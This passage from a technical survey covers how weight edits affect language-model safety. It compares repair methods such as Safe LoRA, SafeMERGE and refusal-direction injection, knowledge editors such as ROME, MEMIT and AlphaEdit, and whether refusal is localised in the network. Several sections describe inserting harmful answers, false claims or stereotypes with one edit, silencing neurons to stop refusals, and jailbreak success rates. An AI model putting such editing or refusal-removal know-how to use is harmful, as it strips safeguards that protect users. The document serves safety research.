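Choosing λ is also somewhat risky. Farn and colleagues picked the value with the best task performance on held-out data, without considering safety. Under the same rule, the medical Llama model had an attack success rate on HEx-PHI of 24% when merged with SLERP and 23% with DARE, compared with 4% for plain averaging. Because DARE preserves the expected size of each change, much of its gap from plain averaging may come from a different λ.

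### Repairing only some of the changes

Averaging discards useful changes along with harmful ones, and several methods are designed to separate them. Safe LoRA, from 2024, works on each weight matrix that an adapter changes. It computes the difference V between the chat model's weights and the pretrained model's, then builds a projection C = VVᵀ/‖V‖. Multiplying the fine-tuning change ΔW by C keeps roughly the part of it in the directions that chat training used. Where the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW falls below a threshold, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW.

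Yi and colleagues (2024) use safety data to make a mask that marks which parts of a task vector affect safety. Their method treats those parts separately when it fuses the task vector with the chat model. In the two-weight example, fine-tuning changed the weights by (−0.2, 0.5). A mask that blocked the first change and let the second through would give (1.0, 2.5), a perfect repair. Such a mask is hard to find in a model with billions of weights, many of which may serve both safety and the new task. LED-Merging (2025) applies a similar idea to merging several models. It locates the neurons that matter most to each model and keeps the safety updates separate from those for other tasks.

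Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use Safe LoRA's similarity test to choose where to intervene, but they repair the chosen matrices differently. They train a second adapter on safe answers to harmful requests and mix it into the matrices that fall below the threshold:

ΔW(merged) = α ΔW(fine-tuned) + (1 − α) ΔW(safe)

In the main experiments, α was about 0.7 or 0.8. The method changed 28 of the 64 adapted matrices in Llama 2 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. Training the safe adapter takes at most 2,500 examples, and the same adapter works for every task.

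The table compares the methods on Llama 2 7B after training on biomedical questions and on Qwen2.5 7B after training on mathematics. Each model answered a collection of plain harmful requests, and an answer counts as unsafe if a classifier flagged it.

| Method | Llama 2: biomedical accuracy | Llama 2: unsafe answers | Qwen2.5: mathematics accuracy | Qwen2.5: unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
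| Chat model | 55.2% | 5.0% | 54.6% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 72.6% | 12.5% | 77.0% | 22.1% |
| Safety vector | 57.1% | 5.8% | 56.3% | 18.3% |
| Merging with chat model | 64.5% | 8.1% | 65.7% | 17.7% |
| Safe LoRA | 71.4% | 10.7% | 78.1% | 19.4% |
| SafeMERGE | 72.2% | 8.1% | 78.4% | 10.1% |

SafeMERGE has the best balance in both models. The safety vector does far worse here than in the original experiments, where it reduced task performance very little. Djuhera and colleagues built their own version of the vector from different harmful data because the original data was unavailable. Their version of merging with the chat model may also differ from that of Farn and colleagues. The formula Djuhera and colleagues print adds half of the chat model's weights to the fine-tuned model's full weights, so it isn't an average.

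SafeMERGE also merges with a safer model. After training on safe answers, Qwen2.5 gave unsafe responses about 6% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the ordinary chat model. Merging with that chat model would be unlikely to bring the rate below 14.2%, so some of SafeMERGE's lead probably comes from the extra safety training rather than the choice of matrices.

The similarity test also cannot distinguish fine-tuning that strengthened chat training from fine-tuning that undid it. Reversing ΔW also reverses CΔW, so a change and its exact opposite have the same cosine similarity. The test can detect only whether fine-tuning moved the weights in directions that chat training had used. Even so, selecting matrices by Euclidean distance instead reduced the mathematics accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 78.5% to 42.1% and made the model less safe. A comparison with randomly chosen matrices would show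 how much of the safety gain depends on the selection.

Farn et al. and Djuhera et al. both state that they ran no jailbreak tests. Their main results also don't include over-refusal, so the models that regained safety could also be refusing more harmless requests.

### Adding the refusal direction to the weights

Removing the refusal direction from a model's weights suppresses refusals, so adding it might strengthen them. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, do this with a change they call rank-one safety injection. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream,

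W′ = W + α r̂ w̄ᵀ

where r̂ is the refusal direction, computed from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an input x, the edit adds α(w̄ᵀx) units of r̂ to the output, and w̄ᵀx is simply the average of the numbers that W would have produced.

In the earlier example, r̂ = (0.8, 0.6) and the matrix has rows (4, −3) and (3, 4). The input (2, 1) gives (5, 10), whose average is 7.5. With α = 0.1, the edit adds 0.75 × (0.8, 0.6), so the output becomes (5.6, 10.45). But the input (−2, −1) gives an average of −7.5, so the edit pushes the output away from refusal by the same amount. The method therefore depends on typical inputs producing a push toward refusal, which the researchers have to check by testing.

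The edit worked in the nine chat models tested. Yi 6B refused 81% of harmful requests before the edit and 99.5% afterwards. Unlike most repair studies, this one also tested jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, a large collection of jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 91% to 37% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 15% to 2% in Llama 3.1 8B. The models still answered nearly all of 512 ordinary instructions, though compliance fell from 98.6% to 91.4% in the smallest Qwen model. Ordinary instructions are an easy test of over-refusal because few look dangerous.

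The edit restored little of the refusal behavior lost in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on general instructions reduced its refusal rate from 99.8% to 82.7%, and adding the refusal direction raised it only to 85.5%. Safe LoRA reached 95.5% in the same test. Fine-tuning may have changed how later layers respond to the direction, in which case adding more of it would not help much.

### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunings

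A vector that makes a model refuse can also be computed from two fine-tuned models. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Fierro and Roger, 2026) fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracts the second copy's weights from the first's. If both copies learn the same style and subject matter, those shared changes largely cancel. Adding the resulting vector to a model's weights strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour. The paper uses this method to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and to induce misalignment.

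*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* also compares such vectors with the weight changes from other people's fine-tuning to detect emergent misalignment. In a forum post about the paper, the researchers warn that the method may suppress only the kinds of misalignment that humans can recognise and miss subtler ones.

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) restrict this approach to a small part of the network. They want a model to refuse a chosen category, such as crime or legal advice, without refusing much else. They first estimate how much each channel in the MLP output matrices contributes to the difference between refusing and complying. They then fine-tune one copy of the model to refuse harmful prompts and another to comply with them, allowing only the top 15 or 20% of channels to change. These channels hold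 less than 5% of the model's weights.

The edit for crime raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 42% to 84% on harmful prompts and from 1.2% to 2.6% on harmless ones. When all the MLP output channels were edited instead, the model refused 86% of harmful prompts but also 15.4% of harmless ones. The edit for crime also raised refusals on WildJailbreak from 32% to 84%. Scores for knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, but the edit for sexual content lowered the instruction-following score by 8.5 points. Harmful and harmless prompts were harder to separate for medical advice, where the edited model refused only 51% of the prompts it should have refused and 10.8% of harmless ones.

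### Carrying refusal from English to other languages

Many models refuse harmful requests in English but answer them in languages with less training data. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, try to close this gap with a single calculation. They pick out MLP neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, then look for a change ΔW to those neurons' weights that minimises

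‖X_harm ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X_harm holds the inputs to the neurons for harmful prompts in the weaker languages, and D is the gap between the neurons' current activations and those produced by the English prompts. The first term closes the gap, the second limits ΔW's effect on harmless prompts, and the third keeps ΔW small. The method also limits ΔW to a low rank. The problem then has an exact solution, so no training is necessary.

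The tests used 313 harmful requests in each language. In Qwen2.5 3B, unsafe answers fell from 61 to 14 in English, from 100 to 41 in Hebrew and from 157 to 112 in Bengali. In Llama 3.2 1B, they fell from 149 to 81 in Japanese but rose from 109 to 115 in Hebrew. Accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge mostly stayed close to its original level. The main experiments don't measure over-refusal, and the second term protects only harmless prompts that resemble the samples used in the calculation.

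### Would other weights have worked as well?

A successful edit shows that the change is enough to produce refusals on the tested prompts. It would be stronger evidence of where safety is stored if the same edit failed elsewhere in the network. Kasliwal and colleagues tested this by repeating their procedure on the channels they had ranked least important for refusal. The table gives averages across their five categories.

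| Channels edited | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful refused | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless refused | Gemma 3 4B: harmful refused | Gemma 3 4B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 1.2% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
| Highest-ranked | 65.0% | 5.6% | 69.0% | 5.6% |
| Lowest-ranked | 44.7% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 8.2% |
| All | 65.0% | 8.3% | 65.9% | 5.2% |

In Gemma, editing the lowest-ranked channels worked almost as well as editing the highest-ranked ones, though it led to more refusals of harmless prompts. In Llama, it worked clearly less well but still added 19 points, with almost no increase in such refusals. The comparison may understate what the lowest-ranked channels can do, because the team had tuned the strength of the edit for the highest-ranked ones. The low rate of refusals of harmless prompts in Llama suggests that the team could have used a stronger edit there.

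Editing the channels that Kasliwal and colleagues ranked lowest still raised refusals of sexual content from 8% to 46% in Llama and from 8% to 71% in Gemma. These results don't quite fit their conclusion that the ranking finds the channels that cause refusal, and that editing other channels works well only on crime and hate speech, where the original models already refuse often. The ranking does seem to help in Llama, but editing many different channels can evidently add refusal.

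The other edits gave similar results. Abu Shairah and colleagues injected the refusal direction into randomly chosen layers of two models. Refusals rose much as they did when the team edited a block of neighbouring layers, although the results varied a lot with the choice of layers. In one run, Yi 6B refused every harmful request after they edited a random half of its layers. Liang and colleagues replaced their chosen neurons in Llama 3.2 1B with a set picked by a different method. The average attack success rate fell from 28% to 15% with the new set and to 18% with their own, though the two sets may overlap.

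These results are less surprising because layers share a residual stream, so edits in quite different places can push later layers towards refusal in a similar way. Refusal being easy to install is therefore compatible with the evidence against a distinct safety subspace.

An edit can make a model refuse plain harmful requests without restoring everything else safety training provides. Abu Shairah and colleagues also edited a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developer had deliberately trained to ignore safety. The edit raised its refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 66% to 100%, and the model still answered every ordinary instruction in the test. But jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character without rules still succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 90% before the edit.

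## Does editing facts in a model damage its safety?

Changing one or a few harmless facts usually has little measurable effect on a model's safety. Dozens or thousands of such edits can weaken it, mostly as part of a wider loss of ability. But a single edit with harmful content can also weaken safety. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, inserted one harmful answer into Llama 2 7B chat. On their own question set, the share of unethical answers on the same topic rose from 28% to 59% on average, while the model's knowledge score hardly changed.

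### How ROME rewrites a fact

Locate-and-edit methods treat W, the last matrix of an MLP in a middle layer, as a store of keys and values. In the earlier example of a company with a new chief executive, the key is the vector k that the company's name produces, and the value is the output Wk. To find the layers responsible, researchers use causal tracing, in which they corrupt the model's activations, restore them in one place at a time, and see which restoration brings back the right answer.

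ROME, an editor from 2022, changes the value for one key. It searches for a value v₁ that makes the model give the new answer, then alters W so that the key k₁ produces it. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give the change in a simple form:

Δ = (v₁ − Wk₁)k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁)

The first bracket is the difference between the desired value and the current one. Every row of Δ is a multiple of k₁, so Δ is a rank-one update.

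For example, suppose W has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and k₁ is (1, 2). Then Wk₁ is (4, 6), and storing the new fact means changing it to (9, 1). The difference is (5, −5) and k₁ᵀk₁ is 5, so Δ has rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The edited matrix W + Δ has rows (3, 3) and (−1, 1), and it maps k₁ to (9, 1).

The edit also changes the value for any other key that overlaps with k₁. The original version of ROME reduces this by replacing k₁ᵀ with k₁ᵀC⁻¹ in both the numerator and the denominator. C measures how common each direction is among keys from a large sample of text, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the update's effect along the common directions.

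AlphaEdit, from 2024, goes further by keeping the values of preserved facts exactly the same. It builds a projection P with PK₀ = 0, where the columns of K₀ are the keys of those facts, and restricts the update to the form ΔP, so that (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀. The table shows both kinds of update on the example, with (1, 1) as the protected key.

| Update | Value for edited key (1, 2) | Value for (1, 1) | Value for (2, −1) |
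|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 6 | 3, 3 | 3, −3 |
| Simple rank-one | 9, 1 | 6, 0 | 3, −3 |
| Protecting (1, 1) | 9, 1 | 3, 3 | −12, 12 |

The simple update disturbs (1, 1) but not (2, −1), which is at right angles to the edited key. Protecting (1, 1) requires a change to the matrix about three times as large, which badly disturbs the unprotected (2, −1). A real matrix has thousands of dimensions, so an editor has far more room to avoid such damage. But the projection doesn't protect the model's responses to harmful requests whose keys are missing from the sample.

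### Inserting many facts

MEMIT, from 2023, inserts a whole batch of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and the desired values as the columns of V₁, its update for one layer is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λC)⁻¹

A larger λ preserves common keys better but inserts the new facts less accurately. Suresh and Hariharan give a simpler version that replaces C with the identity matrix, so it penalises large changes equally in every direction.

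People also edit models repeatedly as facts change. Each edit starts from the weights the previous one left, so small side effects can accumulate. AlphaEdit doesn't fully prevent this. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains that AlphaEdit's projection comes from a finite sample of keys and is only approximate, so each edit can slightly affect knowledge the method was supposed to protect.

### Editors that leave the original weights alone

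Some editors store new facts outside the original weights. SERAC sends questions about edited facts to an auxiliary model, GRACE adds a module that intervenes when an input matches an edit, and WISE keeps its changes in a separate memory. In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt.

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these methods by locality, the share of unrelated questions that the model answers the same way after an edit. On Llama 3 8B, WISE scored 100%, an in-context method 64%, ROME 42% and MEMIT 37%. Another editor, Knowledge Neurons, scored 96%, but only because it failed to insert the new facts.

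Editing methods that leave the weights alone can still damage the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, found that 50 edits with GRACE, one such method, reduced Llama 2 7B's score on the knowledge test MMLU from 45.9% to 24.0%, and 100 edits reduced it to zero. SERAC and GRACE are also incompatible with the standard software for running models quickly, which cut the time for one MMLU run from 840 minutes to 103.

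### What harmless edits do to safety

Li and colleagues also ran the best-known test of whether harmless edits weaken safety. They edited base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, making up to 1,000 edits in the safety tests. The edits came from CounterFact, a collection of false but mostly harmless statements, such as one that gives a country the wrong capital. The editing methods included ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which uses a trained network to compute its weight changes.

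The two safety tests were TruthfulQA, in its multiple-choice form, and ToxiGen, where a model classifies statements as hateful or not. Neither test measured refusal. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B chat.

| Editor and number of edits | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 51.8% | 45.2% |
| ROME, 1 | 29.2% | 52.0% | 45.8% |
| ROME, 20 | 29.1% | 48.7% | 44.2% |
| ROME, 50 | 25.0% | 49.6% | 27.0% |
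| ROME, 100 | 29.7% | 51.4% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT, 50 | 28.2% | 51.5% | 46.8% |
| MEMIT, 100 | 24.7% | 49.0% | 44.9% |
| MEND, 1,000 | 29.5% | 50.6% | 47.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that even dozens of edits can compromise safety. Their best support is a five-point drop in TruthfulQA after 50 edits with ROME, but by then the model had also lost much of its general knowledge. The result for MEMIT is more interesting because after 100 edits, TruthfulQA had fallen by more than five points while MMLU had hardly changed. Even 1,000 edits with MEND had little effect.

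These tests also can't distinguish a safe model from a destroyed one. After 100 edits with ROME, the model could no longer write sensible answers, yet its safety scores looked almost normal. This is because both safety tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers, whereas this version of MMLU requires a written one. Another Llama 2 chat model, which Knowledge Neurons had reduced to zero on MMLU, still scored 22.8% on TruthfulQA, only about seven points below the intact model. Several destroyed models scored exactly 56.7% on ToxiGen, probably by giving the same answer every time. The intact chat model scored lower. Li and colleagues also suspect that the improvements at 100 edits come from such damage.

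The published table also lists practically identical safety scores for ROME and another editor, PMET, on the base version of Llama 2 from 1 to 100 edits, although ROME destroyed the model's general ability and PMET preserved it. This looks like a copying error, so the chat models' scores are probably more reliable.

### Newer editors and models

So far, few researchers have tested how harmless edits affect refusal. Suresh and Hariharan did so in 2026, using AlphaEdit to make up to 10,000 edits to four models and testing them after every thousand. They used XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts that a model should refuse with harmless prompts that look dangerous.

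Llama 3 8B started with the best XSTest score, which stayed stable for about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. Its other abilities declined too. By 10,000 edits, its MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The other three models began with lower XSTest scores and changed less. Two of them, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, are older models that never had safety training, so their results are little help in judging whether safety training survives editing.

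The experiment combines unsafe and harmless prompts in one score, so the drop could mean that Llama answered more unsafe requests or that it refused more harmless ones. The edited models' text was also often incoherent, possibly because of a software fault. Suresh and Hariharan fixed one bug, but the edited models still produced incoherent text.

Other recent work focuses on preserving facts and abilities. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) introduces an editing method that preserves Llama 3 8B's language understanding, knowledge, mathematics and coding better than AlphaEdit across 10,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) tests whether an editing method inserts facts, applies them to rephrased questions, leaves unrelated facts unchanged and retains earlier edits. A model could do well on all of these measures and still refuse harmful requests less often.

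### Is the damage just a general loss of ability?

Edits can impair a model's judgment without much reducing its knowledge score. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B, then tested it on unedited facts. For each question, the model received one correct document, one outdated document and one deliberately misleading document. Its accuracy fell from 59% before editing to 45% after editing with MEMIT, while its MMLU score fell only from 62.8% to 60.5%.

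Anand also compared the edits with random changes to the weights, measuring how often the model erred when it was confident.

| Change to Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | Increase in confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, 1,000 edits | 60.5% | 0.102 |
| Random change, matched in size to an editor's | 62.5% | 0.005 |
| Much larger random change | 37.3% | 0.088 |

The larger random change damaged the model's knowledge far more than MEMIT did but impaired its judgment slightly less, so a general loss of ability can't explain all of MEMIT's effect on judgment. The experiment didn't test refusal, but it shows that a knowledge test alone isn't enough to check an edited model.

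One proposed cause of such damage is growth in the weights. Each edit adds to the same few matrices, so their outputs can become large enough to outweigh the contributions of other layers. Anand's results suggest that size isn't the whole explanation, since a random change of the same size had almost no effect. The direction of the edits probably matters too, because editing methods align their updates with keys that real text produces, while a random change mostly falls along directions that few inputs use.

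The second proposed cause is disturbed representations, which result from overlap between keys. Suppose each edit shifts the output for an unrelated key by 1%. After 100 edits, the total shift is about 10% if the directions are random, because the shifts largely cancel, and 100% if they all point the same way. Later layers then receive activations unlike those they learned to use. MEMIT changes five layers, and Anand found that applying any one layer's change alone had almost no effect on how the model weighed evidence. Leaving out any one of the five removed about half the effect, so the damage seems to depend on the combination of changes.

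Edits could weaken refusals in the same way, by altering the outputs for keys that harmful requests produce. These experiments don't test this explanation directly. Measuring the refusal direction before and after editing would be a useful way to start testing it.

The number of edits alone doesn't predict when a model will collapse. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), 100 medical edits with MEMIT reduced Llama models' scores on trivia and mathematics to zero, while AlphaEdit preserved most of their abilities. But in Anand's tests, AlphaEdit reduced Qwen2.5 7B to chance accuracy on MMLU after 1,000 edits, and MEMIT did the same to a Mistral model. Anand estimated C from a smaller sample of text than usual, which may have made both editors less precise. The collapsed models still reproduced every edited fact, so checking only the edits would have missed the damage.

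### When the edit itself is harmful

Hazra and colleagues tested whether inserting a harmful answer into a model affects its answers to other harmful questions. They took one question at a time, got a harmful answer from a less restricted model, and used ROME to insert it into Llama 2 7B chat. They then asked the edited model other questions on the same topic and on different topics, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was unethical. The table shows averages across topics for NicheHazardQA, a set of questions they wrote for this test, and HarmfulQA, an older set.

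| Test questions | Unethical answers before | After one edit |
|---|---|---|
| NicheHazardQA, same topic | 28% | 59% |
| NicheHazardQA, other topics | 31% | 34% |
| HarmfulQA, same topic | 22% | 25% |
| HarmfulQA, other topics | 22% | 22% |

The effect was large only within the narrow topics of NicheHazardQA, and ROME's formula may explain why. Hazra and colleagues tied each edit to a phrase from its question, and in their examples this phrase often names the topic. Other questions on the topic are likely to contain the same or similar words, so they produce similar keys and the model retrieves part of the inserted value. HarmfulQA sorts its questions by broad academic subject, such as history or business, so two questions in the same subject may have little in common.

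Many changes in individual answers also cancel out in the net change for other topics. In NicheHazardQA, about 14% of answers to questions on other topics went from ethical to unethical, and about 12% went the other way. Hazra and colleagues emphasise the first figure, which makes the effect on other topics look much larger than the net increase. They also didn't compare harmful edits with harmless ones on the same phrases, so some of the changes may come from editing itself or from random variation in the model's answers.

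The effect was much weaker in other models and with another editing method. Within topics, the average share of unethical answers rose from 30% to 33% in Mistral 7B and from 16% to 24% in Gemma 7B. When Hazra and colleagues used MEMIT instead of ROME on Llama 2 7B, the share rose from 28% to 35%. Making two, three or four edits instead of one did not consistently increase the damage.

### False and biased edits

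In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024), Chen, Huang and colleagues inserted false statements and stereotypes into five models. After they edited Llama 3 8B with a method called ROME, it gave the inserted answer to 90% of direct questions about false common-sense claims and 52% of those about false claims in specialised scientific fields. But a model doesn't always use an inserted falsehood when it reasons. After Mao and colleagues edited the same model with ROME, it reproduced every inserted fact but correctly answered only 21% of questions that required combining facts.

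Bias spread more widely in Chen and colleagues' experiment than harmful answers did in Hazra and colleagues' experiment. When Chen's group used ROME to insert a single gender stereotype into Llama 3 8B, the model also gave more biased answers to questions about race, religion and sexual orientation. On the test they used, BBQ, any answer other than "unknown" counted as biased, so an edit that only made the model more willing to guess would raise every bias score. Putting the stereotype in the prompt had much less effect on general bias than changing the weights did.

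General tests of ability would rarely reveal such an edit. After one biased edit with ROME, Llama 3 8B's score on yes-or-no questions went from 62.4% to 62.0%, and its mathematics score stayed at 99.6%. The mathematics test may have been too lenient to detect small losses, since von Rad and colleagues measured 77% for a later Llama model of the same size. Edits that corrected a false belief changed the scores by similar amounts, so a tester couldn't use these scores to distinguish a malicious edit from a well-meant one.

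Mao and colleagues extended this work in May 2026 with a benchmark that covers false, biased and unsafe edits. After unsafe edits with ROME, Llama 3 8B's scores on the same four general tests again stayed within about a percentage point of the original. The scores for biased edits are identical to those Chen and colleagues published, so they aren't independent confirmation. The benchmark measures whether a model adopts the inserted content and whether unrelated answers change, but not how often the edited model complies with other harmful requests. It therefore doesn't show how far Hazra and colleagues' result extends to newer models.

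Mao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise edits made by ROME and MEMIT, but such classifiers didn't work well on editing methods they hadn't been trained on. Undoing the edits is also difficult without the original weights. *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (2025) points out that people who download models have no reliable information about what others have changed in them.

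### One harmful edit compared with many harmless ones

Researchers have used ROME to make both harmless and harmful edits to Llama 2 7B chat. One harmless edit changed its TruthfulQA score by one point and its ToxiGen score by less, and its MMLU score stayed about the same. Fifty harmless edits lowered its TruthfulQA score by five points and its MMLU score by 18. One harmful edit about doubled its unethical answers within a narrow topic, while its MMLU score stayed within half a point of the original 46.9%.

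The content of the edits therefore matters more than their number when the aim is to damage a model's safety and leave its other abilities intact. But the comparison is incomplete, because Li and colleagues didn't ask their edited models harmful questions. A single harmless edit may also change some refusals, and TruthfulQA would be unlikely to detect those changes.

### Editing a model to reduce harmful output

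Weight edits can also make a model safer. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes DINM, which locates neurons linked to toxic output and edits them to make the model more resistant to jailbreaks. Some safety edits start from a pattern in the activations instead of a fact, much like the edits that install refusal. *Steer2Edit* (2026), for example, turns such patterns into weight changes. In most tests, these changes made models refuse more jailbreaks with less loss of utility than adjusting the activations directly.

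An edit that makes a model more resistant to jailbreaks can also make its writing slightly more toxic. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) reports an edit that cut the share of jailbreak prompts answered from 92% to 5% in one model and from 25% to 2% in another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the toxicity of the first model's text rose from 0.10 to 0.13, and its score for threatening language rose from 0.01 to 0.05. In the second model, toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.07. The first model's increases are small, but a test of jailbreaks alone would have missed them.

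## Is safety held in a small part of the network or spread through it?

Neither answer fits all the evidence. Disabling a small share of a model's weights can stop most refusals, but different methods find different weights. The most thorough search for a linear subspace that holds only safety found none. Researchers also use "localised" for several independent claims, so some results that look contradictory don't conflict.

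### Four claims and how to test them

| Claim | What it says | Experiment that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Deleting a small set of weights stops refusals and leaves utility nearly unchanged | Delete the set, then compare with deleting random sets of the same size |
| Sufficiency | A small set of weights is enough to produce refusals | Copy the set into a model without safety training |
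| Exclusive subspace | A linear subspace affects safety and nothing else | Filter it out of a weight update and see whether only safety changes |
| Redundancy | Several parts can each sustain refusal | Disable one part, see whether refusals continue, and repeat with the others |

If one part of a network detects harm and another turns that signal into a refusal, both parts are necessary and neither is sufficient alone, so deleting either one stops refusals. If two parts can each detect harm and refuse, either is sufficient alone, and neither is necessary because the network can still refuse when one is deleted.

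Safety can be redundant and still be held in a small part of the network. If two parts each hold 1% of the weights and can each produce refusals on their own, deleting both stops refusals, and together they are only 2% of the model.

### Small sets that refusal needs

Wei and colleagues' deletions in Llama 2 chat tested whether the deleted parts were necessary for safety. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests both necessity and sufficiency. It attaches a mask to every attention head and MLP neuron, where 1 leaves the unit's output alone and 0 silences it. Gradient descent chooses the masks using 100 examples. One set of masks, which tests necessity, is optimized to stop the model refusing while silencing as few units as possible, and the other, which tests sufficiency, is optimized to keep it refusing while silencing as many as possible.

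The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The unfamiliar requests come from AgentHarm, a collection the team did not use to train the masks.

| Version | Heads kept | Neurons kept | Familiar harmful requests answered | Unfamiliar ones answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 69.7% |
| Small set removed | 96.97% | 99.21% | 96.9% | 81.5% | 64.2% |
| Only a small set kept | 0.32% | 1.38% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

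The middle row is good evidence that a small set of units is necessary for safety, though the model also lost about an eighth of its margin over guessing on MMLU. The last row is much weaker evidence that the set is sufficient, because a network stripped of 99% of its units might have an attack success rate of zero because it writes gibberish or refuses everything. Yu and colleagues recognise this problem in another experiment, where a model that scored zero had also lost all its ability in mathematics.

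The set of units necessary for refusal also can't be the same as the set that was kept on its own, since one contains more attention heads and the other more neurons. Silencing just 0.32% of neurons, with no heads removed, raised the attack success rate to 96%. More than one small set of units is therefore necessary for refusal, as one would expect if refusal depends on several steps in a row.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) tests whether the activations of a small set of neurons are enough to produce safe behavior. The experiment took models that had only supervised training and copied in activations from versions that also had preference training. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons (3 to 6% of the total) recovered over 90% of the safety performance. Copying those of the same number of random neurons in each layer did significantly worse. But copied activations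 already contain the results of computation elsewhere in the donor model, so a few neurons can carry the signal to refuse even if a large share of the weights helps to produce it.

Some neurons also act as backups for others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for these backups in ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They held each neuron they found at its average activation on safe prompts, then searched again for neurons that had taken over its role, for up to three rounds. This identified an average of 88 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Silencing them lowered the refusal rate for harmful text requests by 9 to 33 percentage points. In a separate test, eight of the ten models refused over 90% of such requests before any neurons were silenced, so most refusals probably survived.

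The same search found at most nine neurons per model for harmful images, and silencing them had no consistent effect. About five directions in the activations captured safety for text, compared with at least 50 for images. Whether safety is localised can therefore depend on how the harmful content reaches the model.

### Searching for a subspace that holds only safety

Repair methods such as Safe LoRA assume that the directions in which safety training moved the weights are specifically tied to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025, revised 2026) on five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5.

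They subtracted the pretrained weights from the chat model's weights to get an alignment update. Singular value decomposition then ranked the directions in each matrix of this update by how much of the change they accounted for. If U holds the top k directions as columns, the projection is P = UUᵀ, and any later update Δ splits into two parts:

Δ = PΔ + (I − P)Δ

For example, if Δ is (3, 4) and the top direction is (1, 0), the parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4). The first part has 9/25, or 36%, of the update's squared length (its "energy" in the paper). Chat training also teaches other skills, so the team repeated its tests with updates from fine-tuning pretrained models only on safe answers.

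The researchers fine-tuned each chat model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. They kept only the part of each update that lay in the top alignment directions. The share of energy kept grew in line with the number of directions, and it was the same for useful updates, harmful updates and random directions. If the alignment directions were specific to safety, they should have held more of the harmful update than of the useful one.

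However, the effects differed even when the energy was equal. The table shows the results of keeping half of the directions, either the top half or a random half. Harmfulness is a model judge's average rating, from 1 to 5, of answers to harmful requests.

| Model | Mathematics, before → after full update | Top half | Random half | Harmfulness, before → after full update | Top half | Random half |
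|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 25% | 23% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 76% | 74% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 |

The top directions made both mathematics training and harmful training more effective. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a model learns easily in these directions, whatever it is learning.

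The amplification was not always equal. In Llama 2, the top half of the directions produced 52% of the full increase in harmfulness, compared with 21% for the random half. For mathematics, the shares were 60% and 50%. The top directions may be partly connected to safety in this model, but the harmfulness and mathematics scales are hard to compare, and the mathematics scores are rounded.

A more practical test used a mixture of 20% harmful examples and 80% mathematics. This time the team removed the part of the update in the top alignment directions, hoping to filter out the harm. Harmfulness and mathematics performance fell together, which suggests that the two don't lie in separate directions. Removing the top alignment directions reduced mathematics performance more than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. These results come from the paper's graphs, because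 the accompanying tables are labelled as keeping the directions, and their scores rise with the share of directions, as they would in that case.

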